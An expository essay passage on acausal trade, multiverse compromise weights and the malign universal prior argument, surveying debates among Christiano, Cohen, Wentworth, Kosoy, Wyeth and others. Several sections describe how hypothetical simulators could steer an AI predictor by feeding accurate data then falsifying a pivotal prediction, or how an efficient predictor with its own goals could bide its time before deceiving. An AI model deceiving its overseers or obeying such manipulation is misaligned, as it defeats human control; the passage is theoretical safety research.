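A person who gives universe S a million times too much weight makes terrible sacrifices for it only if their own weights decide how they use their home resources. In the exchange with Dai about richer universes, Christiano argued that with enough trade, agents would use their home resources according to what those resources are worth to everybody. Their own weights would decide only what they ask for in return.

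### Prices in place of private weights

Suppose an agent cares only about very large universes but is in a small one. Without trade, it has no reason to settle distant galaxies. But if agents elsewhere care about small universes, they will do something for it in a large universe in exchange for the use of those galaxies, so it settles them. A neighbour who cares about small universes would also settle them, but keep them. Christiano compares this to choosing between work and leisure, where how many hours you should work depends on the price of what you produce, not on how much you would like to own it.

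The argument assumes a market in equilibrium, without friction or market failures. Everyone then acts in their own universe as if they shared one utility function, determined by the prices. Christiano applied this to someone who gives 50% to a theory on which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly and 50% to one on which all universes matter. That person should probably still secure resources in this universe first, and later trade them or use them to look for ways to influence other universes.

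Weights still matter because they help set the prices. Christiano would estimate prices from the preferences of everyone who controls astronomical resources, counting each in proportion to the market value of what they control. Our own preferences are some evidence of what the others want, but the full range of preferences is probably wider, which makes it less likely that small universes are nearly worthless.

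A market can value resources in small universes above the average weight that traders give them. For example, large universes might contain 1,000 units of resources in total and small ones 1 unit. Traders with 90% of the purchasing power give small universes no weight, and the other 10% care equally about a unit anywhere. On average, a unit in a small universe has a tenth of the weight of a unit in a large one. But it sells for a full unit in a large universe, because the 10% can easily afford the entire supply and would bid against each other at any lower price.

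Dai objected that Christiano was using successful trade as the baseline. Dai didn't think acausal trade was much more likely to work than other ways of influencing richer universes, such as getting out of a simulation, and preferred to compare all of them with creating worthwhile lives here. The objection limits how far an agent can rely on prices instead of weights. If trade has a 1% chance of working, an agent that gives its home universe no weight should value home resources at only about 1% of their market price.

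### Two worlds of equal size

Trade also requires an exchange rate that both sides would accept. In an example with two worlds, A and B, each world has the same resources and one agent in charge. The agents want different goods, and their utility is linear, so twice as much is twice as good. They predict each other perfectly and therefore keep their bargains.

Suppose both agents give B a thousand times the weight of A, as they would under the universal prior if B took about ten fewer bits to specify. A's agent then values all of A as much as 0.1% of B, so it would give up all of A for anything more than that. B's agent values A the same way and would offer at most 0.1% of B for it, so neither can gain by trading.

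Now suppose A's physics lets it make what B's agent wants twice as efficiently as B does. B's agent will trade up to 0.2% of B for all of A, and any share between 0.1% and 0.2% benefits both agents. If the share is 0.15%, A's agent gets one and a half times the value it could have produced alone, and A produces only goods for B's agent.

| Weights and efficiency | Least that A's agent accepts for all of A | Most that B's agent would pay | Result |
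|---|---|---|---|
| Both weight B 1,000 times A | 0.1% of B | 0.1% of B | Nobody gains |
| The same, but A makes what B's agent wants twice as efficiently | 0.1% of B | 0.2% of B | Both gain at any price in between |
| Each weights its own world 1,000 times the other | 1,000 worlds like B | 0.1% of B | No bargain exists |
| Each weights the other's world 1,000 times its own | 0.1% of B | All of B | Large gains |

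In the last case the agents can simply swap worlds, which makes each of them a thousand times better off.

A short formula covers all four cases. Let r_A be the weight that A's agent gives B divided by the weight it gives A, and let r_B be the same ratio for B's agent. Let e_A be how efficiently A makes what B's agent wants, compared with B, and let e_B be how efficiently B makes what A's agent wants, compared with A. If A's agent gives up a share a of its world for a share b of B, it gains when b × e_B × r_A > a. B's agent gains when a × e_A > b × r_B. Some pair of shares satisfies both conditions only if

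e_A × e_B × r_A > r_B.

If the agents use the same measure, r_A equals r_B and the two cancel. The measure then has no effect on whether they trade or on what A produces. It affects only the exchange rate, and therefore how much each agent gets. In the second case, A's agent can get at most 0.2% of B, because both agents give its world so little weight.

When the agents use different measures, the ratios can create a bargain or prevent one. If each favours its own world by a thousand to one, they can trade only if e_A × e_B is more than a million. In the opening example, the universal prior gives universe S about a billion times the weight of universe F, and the simple speed prior does the reverse. If the agent in F uses the universal prior and the agent in S uses the speed prior, each gives more weight to the other's universe and would gladly trade. If they swap measures, each favours its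 own universe, and they can trade only if e_A × e_B is more than about 10^18.

### What each universe would produce

The April 2026 post *Universes can specialize* applies this reasoning to our own future. Suppose your values are linear and the best way to satisfy them with our universe's resources is to make "widgets". Other universes, many of them not made of atoms, may be far better places to satisfy your values, while ours may be better suited to making "diamonds", which someone elsewhere wants. With mature technology, people here could simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, and cooperate only with those who cooperate in return. The post argues that if people mostly get this right, our universe will mostly end up full of diamonds.

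Trade between universes relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a producer should make whatever it gives up least to make, so even a universe that is bad at making everything has something to sell. Trades can also involve more than two parties. For example, we might make diamonds to earn credit with the people who want them, then spend that credit wherever in the multiverse it does most for our own values.

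Sellers may not earn much from these trades. In the post's example, Alice badly wants a particular QR code to exist somewhere in your universe. You can't charge her what it is worth to her, because your neighbours can make it too, and competition brings the price down to the cost of making it. Buyers with unusual tastes that are cheap to satisfy therefore do very well. A seller can charge more only for something that few others can supply.

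Anthony DiGiovanni and Emery Cooper, who have both studied acausal cooperation, commented on the thesis. DiGiovanni's impression was that researchers already accepted it as a baseline, which other economic considerations might change. Cooper also found it plausible that universes with different physics should specialise, but expected "compromise goods" to matter a lot. For example, many values concern groups of complex minds, so a single society might satisfy several of them at once. The post's author thinks compromise goods matter less than specialisation, and doubts that much compromise is possible between values as rigid as maximising paperclips and maximising staples.

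Other readers doubted that such trade would happen. One pointed out that people would have to learn what distant minds value and care about places they can never reach, and that the distant minds would have to want something different. If most advanced minds end up with similar values, there is nothing to trade. Another argued that what other universes produce is fixed, so making less of what you want is a pure loss. The author replied that distant predictors respond to your policy, so their production isn't fixed in that sense. The same reader then suggested that natural selection would make societies that sacrifice their own rewards rare, leaving few trading partners even if the logic is sound.

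The author also doubts that a market is quite the right model. Cooperating agents might instead agree on one combined utility function and each maximise it in their own universe, in which case comparative advantage may not matter.

### One set of weights for everyone

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops this alternative, which relies on correlation, so the agents don't have to simulate one another. In a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people who reason alike each choose between taking $5 and giving every other player $2. Each gets $5 if they all take the money and $38 if they all give. Because they reason alike, a player who decides to give should expect most of the others to give too.

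Agents in different universes are in a similar position if each can do something that others value and give up little by doing it. They don't need to find partners who can help them in return. If you help someone who can do nothing for you, agents who reason like you are more likely to help people who can do nothing for them, and you may be one of those people.

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same function,

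u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + ... + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first agent's utility function and λ₁ is how much that agent's values count in the compromise. These compromise weights are separate from the measure, which each agent has already used in working out its own utility. The formula follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the common function always ranks one option at least as high as another when every agent does, it has to be a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on itself.

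A weighted sum is practical because agents who cannot communicate can each maximise their own part of it. This works as long as the value of what happens in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another. It fails for someone who wants a particular theorem proved somewhere but doesn't care about further proofs, because no agent knows whether another has already proved it.

Oesterheld opposes weights that favour one's own values. Suppose two agents in similar positions often choose between a gain for themselves and a larger gain for the other. If each counts its own values double, it keeps a gain of 10 even when it could have given the other 19. Both would do better if they gave both sets of values equal weight. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that biased weights always forgo some gains, and has no formal proof.

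Neutral weights are hard to define because utility functions have no common scale. Multiplying an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its behaviour unchanged but gives it a hundred times the influence when agents' utilities are added together. A common remedy is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but that can give some agents no reason to join the compromise. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on these terms spends half their fortune on what the beggar wants and gets little in return.

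Unequal measures cause the same problem. Suppose A's agent gives 99.9% of its weight to B, while B's agent weights both worlds equally. After rescaling, the sum is highest if A's agent gets all of B and B's agent gets all of A. A's agent goes from 0.001 to 0.999, while B's agent stays at 0.5.

Oesterheld therefore suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps relative to the resources they contribute. If gains didn't depend on resources, an agent whose values were already well represented would have little reason to contribute. Choosing weights this way still requires comparing agents' utilities, but a mistake in the comparison would only change how the gains are divided and wouldn't leave anyone worse off than before.

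Sometimes no choice of weights makes everyone better off. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with different tastes own six cakes in two flavours. They could redistribute the cakes so that everyone benefits. But maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake of each flavour to whoever gets the most weighted utility from it, so at least one player gets nothing. The only exception is a tie, when the sum doesn't determine who gets the cake.

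The two worlds have this problem even when A makes what B's agent wants twice as efficiently. If the compromise gives A's agent slightly less weight than B's agent, B's agent gets both worlds. If it gives A's agent slightly more, A's agent gets all of B, and B's agent gets only A, which it considers almost worthless. At exactly equal weights, the weighted sum is the same however they divide B. Giving A's agent 0.15% of B in exchange for A would then be among the best outcomes, but so would giving it none of B or all of it. The weighted sum doesn't settle the division as an exchange rate would, so agents who share a measure and have linear values need to agree on more than the weights.

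### Bargains made before the facts are known

The best compromise also depends on when the agents choose it. In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each control a distant cake machine tomorrow, but neither yet knows which flavour its machine makes. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will choose between sending itself some cake and sending the other agent 20% more.

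Suppose a portion of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 and a portion of the favourite is worth 2. If both agents are selfish, each gets 1 or 2 depending on the flavour, an average of 1.5. If they agree today to count their utilities equally, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour better. That agent gets 2.2 portions, worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2. If they wait until they know the flavour and then choose weights that benefit both, each gets 1.2 portions from the other, and the average over the two flavours is only 1.8.

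Agents who agree on the weights before learning the flavour therefore do best on average, but only if the unlucky one keeps the agreement afterwards. An updateless agent would keep it, just as it pays Omega after the coin lands heads. If an agent is uncertain about which universe it lives in and then finds itself in the less favourable one, it may have to spend all its resources on others and get nothing in any universe consistent with its observations.

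Oesterheld doubts that the compromise weights would change much once agents have considered a few basic facts, because changing them would require reliable knowledge about the whole multiverse. But knowledge that did change them could be harmful, so agents would want to become updateless before acquiring it.

*Universes can specialize* lists other deals that people might want to honour in this way. They might agree to give each value system more power in the futures where more is at stake for it, as Tom and Eve did, or to shift power from people who happen to live in highly valued universes to everyone else. Agents who dislike risk could also give up some of their average gain for a more certain outcome.

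In a 2017 LessWrong post, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks such bargains go back too far when they cover every agent that might have existed, with weights that ignore which agents actually do. If Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with completely different values would have been born in your place, Armstrong sees no benefit in giving those values any weight now. An agent can gain by committing itself before a coin is tossed, but it can't commit itself before it exists.

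Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone simulated both possible agents beforehand and let them negotiate, an agent that might be one of the simulations could profit from agreeing. A large network of agents that enforced the agreement would also make it worth keeping. And if the worlds in which we were never born are real and we care about them, the agreement is ordinary acausal trade.

The last exception depends on how one reads the weights. If they measure how much the agent cares about each universe, and all the universes exist, the partners can deliver what they promise. If they are probabilities and only one universe exists, most of the partners don't exist. An agent that is already updateless would choose the same policy either way, but Armstrong argues that an agent that hasn't adopted such a policy has no selfish reason to do so once it exists.

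### Paying for one civilisation in particular

Some buyers want to benefit particular people. Suppose an AI destroys humanity in some quantum branches of our universe, while in other branches humans survive and become rich. The survivors could offer the AI something in their own branches if it spares the humans in its branch. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues that they could pay very little, because they would find it very hard to work out which AI to pay and what it wants.

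The survivors know roughly what civilisations like ours look like, but most of the plausible ones they can imagine have almost no weight in the real quantum multiverse. If the survivors lack N bits of the information needed to pick out the real civilisations, only about one part in 2^N of their payment reaches those civilisations. If they offer ten planets and lack 30 bits, about a hundred-millionth of a planet gets there. Survivors in nearby branches might know the exact AI, but Soares thinks any branch that came that close to building it would probably have been destroyed too.

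Soares compares the problem to gas that was squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but far harder to describe one that, like the real one, would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

If the inhabitants of another universe lack N bits about who an agent is, their favour depends less on what that particular agent does, which divides the dependence term in the formula for pull by about 2^N. If the inhabitants of universe S lack 20 bits about who we are, this cancels the extra weight S gets from having a description 20 bits shorter than ours.

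A critic replied that the simulators don't need to identify the real AI if that AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose there are only two AIs with different goals, one real and one simulated. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, and the real AI gets nothing if it gives up a planet. If neither knows which it is, both should give one up. Soares answered that the example assumes the two AIs have comparable weight, when the simulators would actually have to choose from so many possible AIs that any particular simulation would have very little weight. The critic thought this difficulty cancelled out, because a real AI would have just as much trouble working out which AIs physics produces. Neither persuaded the other, and both were willing to bet $100 on how judges would rule.

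Much trade between universes doesn't require this precision. A buyer who wants diamonds doesn't care who makes them, and a seller only needs a rough idea of how common the desire for diamonds is. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators value, for example from how evolution and culture shape values. Finding the right beneficiary is hardest for someone who wants to save one civilisation and would not accept another in its place.

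### Does the universal prior favour cooperation?

Cooperation through correlation works only if an agent's choice is evidence about what others choose. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the universal prior always contains such correlations.

In most models of learning agents, an agent's beliefs about its surroundings are separate from its beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues instead consider agents that give weights to whole universes, each consisting of the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which may include other agents. They measure the link between the two by

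log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the weight of the combination, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. The logarithm is zero if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than independence would predict.

By the theorem, an agent's policy and its environment are dependent in at least one universe under the universal prior, whichever universal machine defines the prior. This dependence can be arbitrarily strong for some policies and environments, because a program can reuse code. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent's policy and another 1,000 to describe a neighbour's. If the two are nearly identical, one program can produce both in little more than 1,000 bits, so the combination weighs about 2^1,000 times as much as it would if the policies were independent.

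An agent has little reason to trade with an exact copy that already wants what it wants. But a related theorem covers policies and environments that share only some of their code. For example, two agents might use the same 10,000-bit reasoning procedure and each need another 100 bits for their goals. A program that stores the procedure once is about half as long as one that stores it twice, so the prior favours universes in which agents reason alike but want different things, as Oesterheld's argument requires of trading partners.

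Whether two agents cooperate depends on how strongly their choices are linked. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, neither of which knows that the other is a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player cares only about the current round, and starts with a credence α that the other is an identical copy. Otherwise, it expects the other to follow a policy drawn at random.

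Cooperating is the better choice once a player is more than 50% confident that the other is a copy. A player with less confidence defects, but each round in which both do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Suppose that 5% of the random policies would defect forever against a defector, and that half of the rest stop defecting after each round. If α is 10%, the players defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards. If α is below about 4.8%, they defect forever, because the other player always remains more likely to be a policy that never stops defecting than a copy.

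Agents in different universes can't observe each other's moves over several rounds, so with these payoffs their starting credence would already have to exceed 50%. Better terms lower the threshold. In the trade of running time for storage, each agent gives up 1 unit and can gain 10, so a 10% credence is enough to break even. Meulemans and colleagues think the universal prior supports a large α, because describing one agent twice takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity.

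The theorem doesn't establish that. Its proof uses specially constructed universes and doesn't show how strongly an agent is linked to any particular partner. The link is positive on average but can be negative for particular combinations. A prior can even contain very strong links and still make exactly the same predictions as one in which policy and environment are independent, so the best policy is the same too.

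These agents also condition on their own actions, as evidential decision theory recommends, and update on what they observe. An updateless agent already chooses one policy for every exact copy of itself, so it needs the links only to predict agents that are less similar to it.

An agent that believes its policy and environment are linked can also get stuck with one policy. It might treat any departure from that policy as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never try anything else. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some beliefs of this kind make keeping that policy the agent's best response. For example, an agent with such beliefs could keep making sacrifices for a distant partner who doesn't exist.

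## Does a simulating universe outweigh the world it copies?

Simulators who want to steer an agent, rather than trade with it, need their copies to carry a lot of weight compared with the original. Otherwise, the agent will plan mainly for the original. According to the malign prior argument, they can do this by putting the copied data where a short program will read it. Cohen, who designed the AI in the dispute about speed priors, doubts that the simulators could know where to put it.

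### Finding the place that the program reads

In Cohen's model, a machine computes a universe on its work tapes and prints data on a separate output tape, which it can write on but never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the universe, so the inhabitants can't see what the machine prints or which part of their world it prints from. Even a small machine with two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states can be in 80 situations, and in each one it can print 0, print 1 or print nothing. That makes 3^80 possible printing rules, and it takes about 127 bits to pick one.

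Cohen argued that however clever the inhabitants are, their guesses about the rule can't be better than the true distribution over rules. If they build a giant beacon, they are assuming without evidence that whatever stands out in their world also matters to the printing rule. If they think they exist because somebody finds the machine's output useful, all they know about the output is that it has been right so far, so their safest policy would be to change nothing.

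Christiano replied in 2021 that the inhabitants don't need to know which machine they are in. The same civilisation appears in infinitely many machines with different rules for printing, and it only has to make enough of them print the right string. It can ignore the rules it can't influence and target many of the others at once. For example, it could write the string in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy collisions that ever happen, and in the records of a quadrillion cameras. Some machines start printing only after an event that has never occurred naturally, and the civilisation could cause that event.

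A camera on Earth, by contrast, is an arbitrary object that nobody designed to be easy to read. Its data might be magnetised spots on a hard drive moving through space, and a program needs many extra instructions to find them. Christiano conceded that the camera appears earlier in history and in a world with less going on, but he expected these advantages to be small.

The inhabitants also can't tell whether a signal they intend as 1 will come out as 0. But a rule that swaps the digits swaps all of them, so its first bit is wrong and the rule is eliminated. This uncertainty lowers the simulators' weight by one bit, or a factor of two, and lowers the weight of the camera's program by the same amount.

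Cohen accepted that the inhabitants have some influence, because writing a particular string somewhere in their world makes the machine more likely to print it. He then proposed a different rival to the simulators, a program that could search possible worlds for data that important decision-makers rely on and print that, rather than locating one camera. It would share the simulators' advantage of ignoring unimportant data, but it would never turn treacherous. Cohen estimated the description lengths as follows.

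| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| A universe in which agents emerge | 18 |
| Printing that has not started before they emerge | 18 |
| Agents who guess a usable place to write | 40, later 25 |
| Agents who decide to copy important data | 15 |
| Agents who later falsify the data | 5 |
| Total for the simulators | 96, later 81 |
| A direct rule for finding important data | 30 |

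On the later figures, the direct rule is 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two million billion times the simulators' weight. But Cohen's ranges were wide, and the simulators could need as few as 44 bits and the direct rule as many as 100.

Christiano questioned the last two penalties on the simulators' side. Together they imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly few. He also suspected that for any rule that finds important decision-makers, there is a simpler rule that finds some pattern simulators could build. Cohen first guessed that the two rules would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other in complexity.

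They also disagreed about whether simulators can save effort by acting only some of the time. Cohen compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which cuts the average cost to $1 but leaves you with only a 1% chance of having shoes. Christiano answered that the simulators' influence doesn't shrink in proportion to how often they act. If they outweigh the honest program by a thousand to one, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and acting half as often only reduces that to 99.8%.

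Christiano's reply seems to answer the original objection, since a civilisation that can influence many places at once doesn't need to know which one a program reads. The comparison with a direct rule is still open, and nobody has written either program.

### What a long record of good predictions proves

Simulators who falsify data lose influence over a predictor that updates on the true data. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, based a general objection on this, arguing that in any computable world, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program once it has enough data. In the long run, the simulators can therefore keep their weight only by predicting as accurately as anyone else could, which leaves them no freedom to push for an outcome they prefer.

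This guarantee limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the simulators' program is 100 bits shorter than the true one. They can predict accurately for years and then, at one crucial moment, give the true outcome no chance. The predictor then gives that outcome a probability of about 2^-100, which counts as 100 bits of error. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows ten errors of this size. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy points out that one such error may be enough. The simulators could persuade an AI to replace itself with another AI that serves them, and by the time the prediction proved false, it would be too late.

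Wentworth also pointed out that the guarantee doesn't apply when the world depends on the predictor. No program can compute the universal prior, so a world whose events depend on the prior's predictions isn't computable. For example, someone could use a copy of the predictor to learn what the original will predict, then make the opposite happen. More commonly, a prediction can help cause the event it predicts, or an agent's actions can affect what it observes next. Predictions used to make important decisions probably affect the world in these ways, so the guarantee is weakest where simulators have the most to gain.

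Meulemans and colleagues extend the guarantee to some of these worlds. Their predictor uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that may use the same device, so the predictor's hypotheses can include worlds that contain predictors like itself. Its total error is at most the description length of the world it is in. But this still limits only the total error, and only on what the agent goes on to observe, so it doesn't help an agent that simulators have deterred from ever departing from one policy.

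A computable version of the predictor might not be safer. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter suggested considering only programs under a fixed length and running time, which preserves the limit on errors. Another replied that the cut-off would probably exclude our universe, because simulating it takes so much computing. The best remaining program might then be an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could wait as long as it chose before making a false prediction.

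A long, uneventful past might still be evidence that nobody is simulating you, but it is much weaker evidence if, as Dai suggests, simulators can keep replacing the copies they alter. Suppose they run a trillion copies and alter one in a thousand every day. Without replacements, only about one untouched copy would be left after 76 years, and together the untouched copies would weigh no more than the original. If the simulators replace each altered copy with one that starts from the present, there are always a trillion copies with an uneventful past. Later copies take slightly more bits to locate, but only about one more each time the simulators' universe doubles in age.

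Wyeth thinks the observer should still learn to expect few interventions. A complete theory of the simulation has to specify when the simulators intervene, and Wyeth expects them to choose pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Such moments become rarer over time because there are only so many short descriptions. At most about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is about a thousandth of the first billion. However, the fear of an intervention could last for many years and return before important decisions.

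An updateless agent gets no protection from this kind of learning, because it keeps the simulators' universe at its original weight.

### What both universes must be like

Wyeth's remaining doubts are about whether suitable universes exist. For example, the simulators' intelligence has to evolve, because a program that described it explicitly would be longer than one that pointed directly to the target's decision-maker.

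The target universe also has to be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the simulators would need far more copies to include it. Its decision-maker has to reason about the simulators, but can do so only approximately, because nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior. Rival simulators have the same difficulty when reasoning about one another.

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist developed this limit into an objection. Simulators in a computable universe can't simulate anybody who uses the real universal prior, so they can study only people who use a computable substitute. A substitute that is useful in practice will favour programs that give answers quickly. The program for the simulators' own universe is very slow, since it computes countless irrelevant galaxies before anyone in it writes down any data. The simulators would therefore have almost no weight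 in the substitutes they can study, though they would still have weight in the universal prior.

The simulators would also have to simulate themselves, because to find out what the substitute predicts, they must simulate a universe in which somebody runs many programs, including the one that computes the simulators' own universe. Each simulation runs more slowly than the universe containing it. By the time the simulated copy of the simulators reaches the moment when a program reads their data, that moment has already passed for the real simulators, and they can no longer change it.

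One reader replied that simulators don't need exact simulations. If a government recruits ten experts to advise it, one of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust and exploit this, without building a copy of the government and the other nine. The reader also doubted that useful theories are always fast to compute, since theories in physics can take enormous amounts of computing.

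nostalgebraist answered with an example from fluid dynamics. Ignoring a small effect usually causes only a small error, but the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing is an exception. A model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. A prior that includes programs reasoning about that same prior may be another exception. If so, we can't assume that simulators who approximate it closely will behave almost like simulators who can compute it.

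Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, expected the prior to be harmless until he estimated the program lengths. The simulators he describes avoid part of nostalgebraist's problem by choosing universes that are computable except for a device that gives the universal prior's predictions. They simulate such a universe until somebody first consults the device, then write down that person's data followed by the continuation the simulators want.

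On Steiner's estimate, the number of people who consult the device matters most. A direct program needs a code that picks out one observer from all similar observers in the universe, while the simulators' code only has to pick out one of the people who consult the device. If only one person ever consults it, identifying the universe is almost enough, and the simulation easily outweighs the direct program. If every similar observer consults it, the two codes are equally long and the simulators have no advantage. But even then, the first person to find the device and base a momentous decision on it would be easy to single out.

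Steiner still thought this had little practical importance. Nobody has such a device, and a predictor that can't run the simulators' universe would struggle to work out what they want. A reader suggested that it could estimate what they would probably do. Steiner doubted this, because living in a simple universe doesn't give people simple desires, as our own case shows. The same difficulty weakens simulators' influence on an updateless agent. If the agent can't work out what they want, it can't adopt a policy of doing it, and the dependence term in the formula for pull falls towards zero.

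In another exchange, a critic suggested that the project might take too many resources to be worth the small influence it gave simulators, especially if they had many rivals. Christiano replied that each simulator's influence is small only if many others are already trying. If few are, each gains a lot, so more will join until joining is no longer worthwhile, and by then simulators hold most of the weight. He conceded that exact copies of another world's history might require too many resources to make. In that case, the real universal prior could be harmless after updating on enough real data. An agent that only estimated the prior might still be vulnerable, because it couldn't tell exact copies from inexact ones any better than the simulators could.

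### Hypotheses written from the agent's viewpoint

Kosoy thinks the simulators' advantage isn't specific to the universal prior. In the usual design, each of an agent's hypotheses predicts what the agent will observe if it acts in a certain way. The laws of physics aren't enough to make that prediction, so the hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into the agent's observations, such as the values of a camera's pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel expect these rules to take more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

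From this viewpoint, it is arbitrary that the agent's data come from a robot rather than a cloud of dust. The simulation hypothesis explains this by supposing that somebody wanted to influence this particular decision-maker. Simulators can also write the data somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons in their universe. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy suggests that this might shorten the description by a hundred bits, which would multiply the simulation's weight by about 10^30.

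The same bias appears when somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All the pixels go black" is a simple event in the agent's data, although it is complicated to describe physically. A hypothesis in which the laws of nature change when the pixels go black is therefore only slightly longer than one in which they stay the same, so even though a towel can't change physics, the agent would take that hypothesis seriously.

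If Kosoy is right, any agent that prefers simple hypotheses written from its own viewpoint is exposed to this danger, including one with a speed prior. The danger also depends on who is reasoning. Simulators have a motive to copy an AI that is about to make an important decision, but not to copy a milkmaid. The AI may therefore become convinced that it is in a simulation, while a milkmaid who has seen the same things has no reason to agree. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann rules out such disagreements between reasoners who share a prior and know each other's conclusions, but the AI and the milkmaid don't really share a prior, because each one's prior is written from its own viewpoint.

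One critic couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy replied that people would feel differently if they knew more about the civilisations in simple universes. For example, they might discover that the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else could.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses that describe the universe without giving any observer a special place. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state contains information about the program's output. The agent locates itself by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code.

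With ordinary probabilities, this method would count almost every program as running everywhere. For example, it would always conclude that the universe is computing 2 + 2. The agent therefore uses sets of probability distributions, without assuming that any one of them is correct, and judges each policy by the worst case. Its values also depend on which programs run. If it valued physical objects instead, it would need rules for recognising them in the physics, and simulators could exploit those rules just as they exploit the rules for reading a camera.

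The agent then cares whether a universe runs a program, but not how many times or where, so extra identical copies add no weight, and neither does being easy to locate. In Dai's comparison, where the two universes have the same laws and equally simple starting conditions, the trillion-to-one ratio would fall to about one to one. But a simulating universe that took 20 fewer bits to specify than the target universe would still get about a million times as much weight.

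Kosoy and Appel also reject the way an ordinary updateless agent chooses its policy partly for the sake of copies that somebody has created with false memories. They object that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its own memory. Their agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only where the universe has actually run all the earlier steps, which excludes copies with an invented past. If Dai's simulators restarted copies from an untouched simulation, those copies would still count, because the simulators would have run the whole history once.

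The theory is unfinished. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that such agents learn better than ordinary ones. Kosoy conjectures that two of them in the same universe would agree about whether they were in a simulation, but hasn't proved that either. The mathematics also means that, roughly, the agent can never prefer that a program not run, even one that simulates torture, which most people would want to prevent. Kosoy considers this conflict with human values the strongest objection to the theory.

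An agent of the usual kind might also discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses if it had a computer to run programs on. Kosoy thinks this would reduce the danger from simulators. But the hypothesis would in effect be a second agent inside the first, and could have harmful goals of its own.

Wyeth partly agrees with Kosoy. The universal prior doesn't assume that whoever uses it is part of the world and runs on a computer, so under it, that fact looks like a coincidence that needs explaining. Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God, which says that you could easily have been a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. Wyeth used to think that a preference for simple explanations defeated both arguments, but now believes that the universal prior gives the argument for simulators more weight than people would.

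Wyeth also gives a reason why the saving can't be very large. A direct program could skip the stars and dust clouds too if it had a short definition of intelligence, and the simulators' universe provides one, because intelligent life fills it. Suppose that universe's laws take 150 bits. A direct program could include them as a definition and look for something similar in our universe, adding little more than 150 bits to its length. The simulators' program needs the same 150 bits to compute their universe, so it can't be much shorter. Like Cohen's direct rule, this gives the direct program most of the simulators' advantage, but it doesn't address the advantage they get from running many copies.

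### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller approaches simulation from the opposite direction, by applying algorithmic probability directly to observers. In *Law without law* (2017), an observer at any moment is a pattern of information, written as a string of bits x. The chance that the observer's next bits will be y is

P(y | x) = P(xy) / P(x),

where P is a version of the universal prior. Müller treats this formula as a law of nature that determines what happens to the observer. Physical worlds are secondary. If an observer's string has a simple explanation, the observer will probably go on having experiences that fit the world it describes.

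*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) uses this to reject the claim that we are probably simulated if simulated people outnumber everyone else. You are the pattern that all your copies have in common, so it makes no sense to ask which copy you are, and their number doesn't matter. You can only ask what will happen next. A laughing face might replace the Moon and announce that you are in a simulation, but an ordinary evening is more likely because it continues your memories more simply.

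In this account, a closed simulation, which takes in no information from outside, has almost no effect on its inhabitants. It displays a process that exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it, so shutting it down leaves them essentially as they were.

Suppose you are watching a simulated person called Charlie, and you put a giant pink rabbit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen is astonished. But what Charlie is likely to experience next depends only on her pattern up to that moment, so she will probably experience an ordinary day without a rabbit. Müller calls the astonished Charlie, who is an unlikely continuation of her, a "probabilistic changeling". If you keep intervening, the traces build up in her pattern until its best explanation includes your world, and you can then affect what she experiences. *Law without law* gives a rough condition for such a mismatch, which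 is that the observer's state takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of the surrounding world and the observer's location in it.

P adds up the same programs as the universal prior, including some that compute universes whose inhabitants copy x and then change what comes next. If Christiano is right that such programs have most of the weight at important moments, Müller's law implies that the altered future is the likely one. Simulators who copy a world faithfully and then intervene once could then have influence, although Müller's account seems to leave them powerless, like the person with the rabbit.

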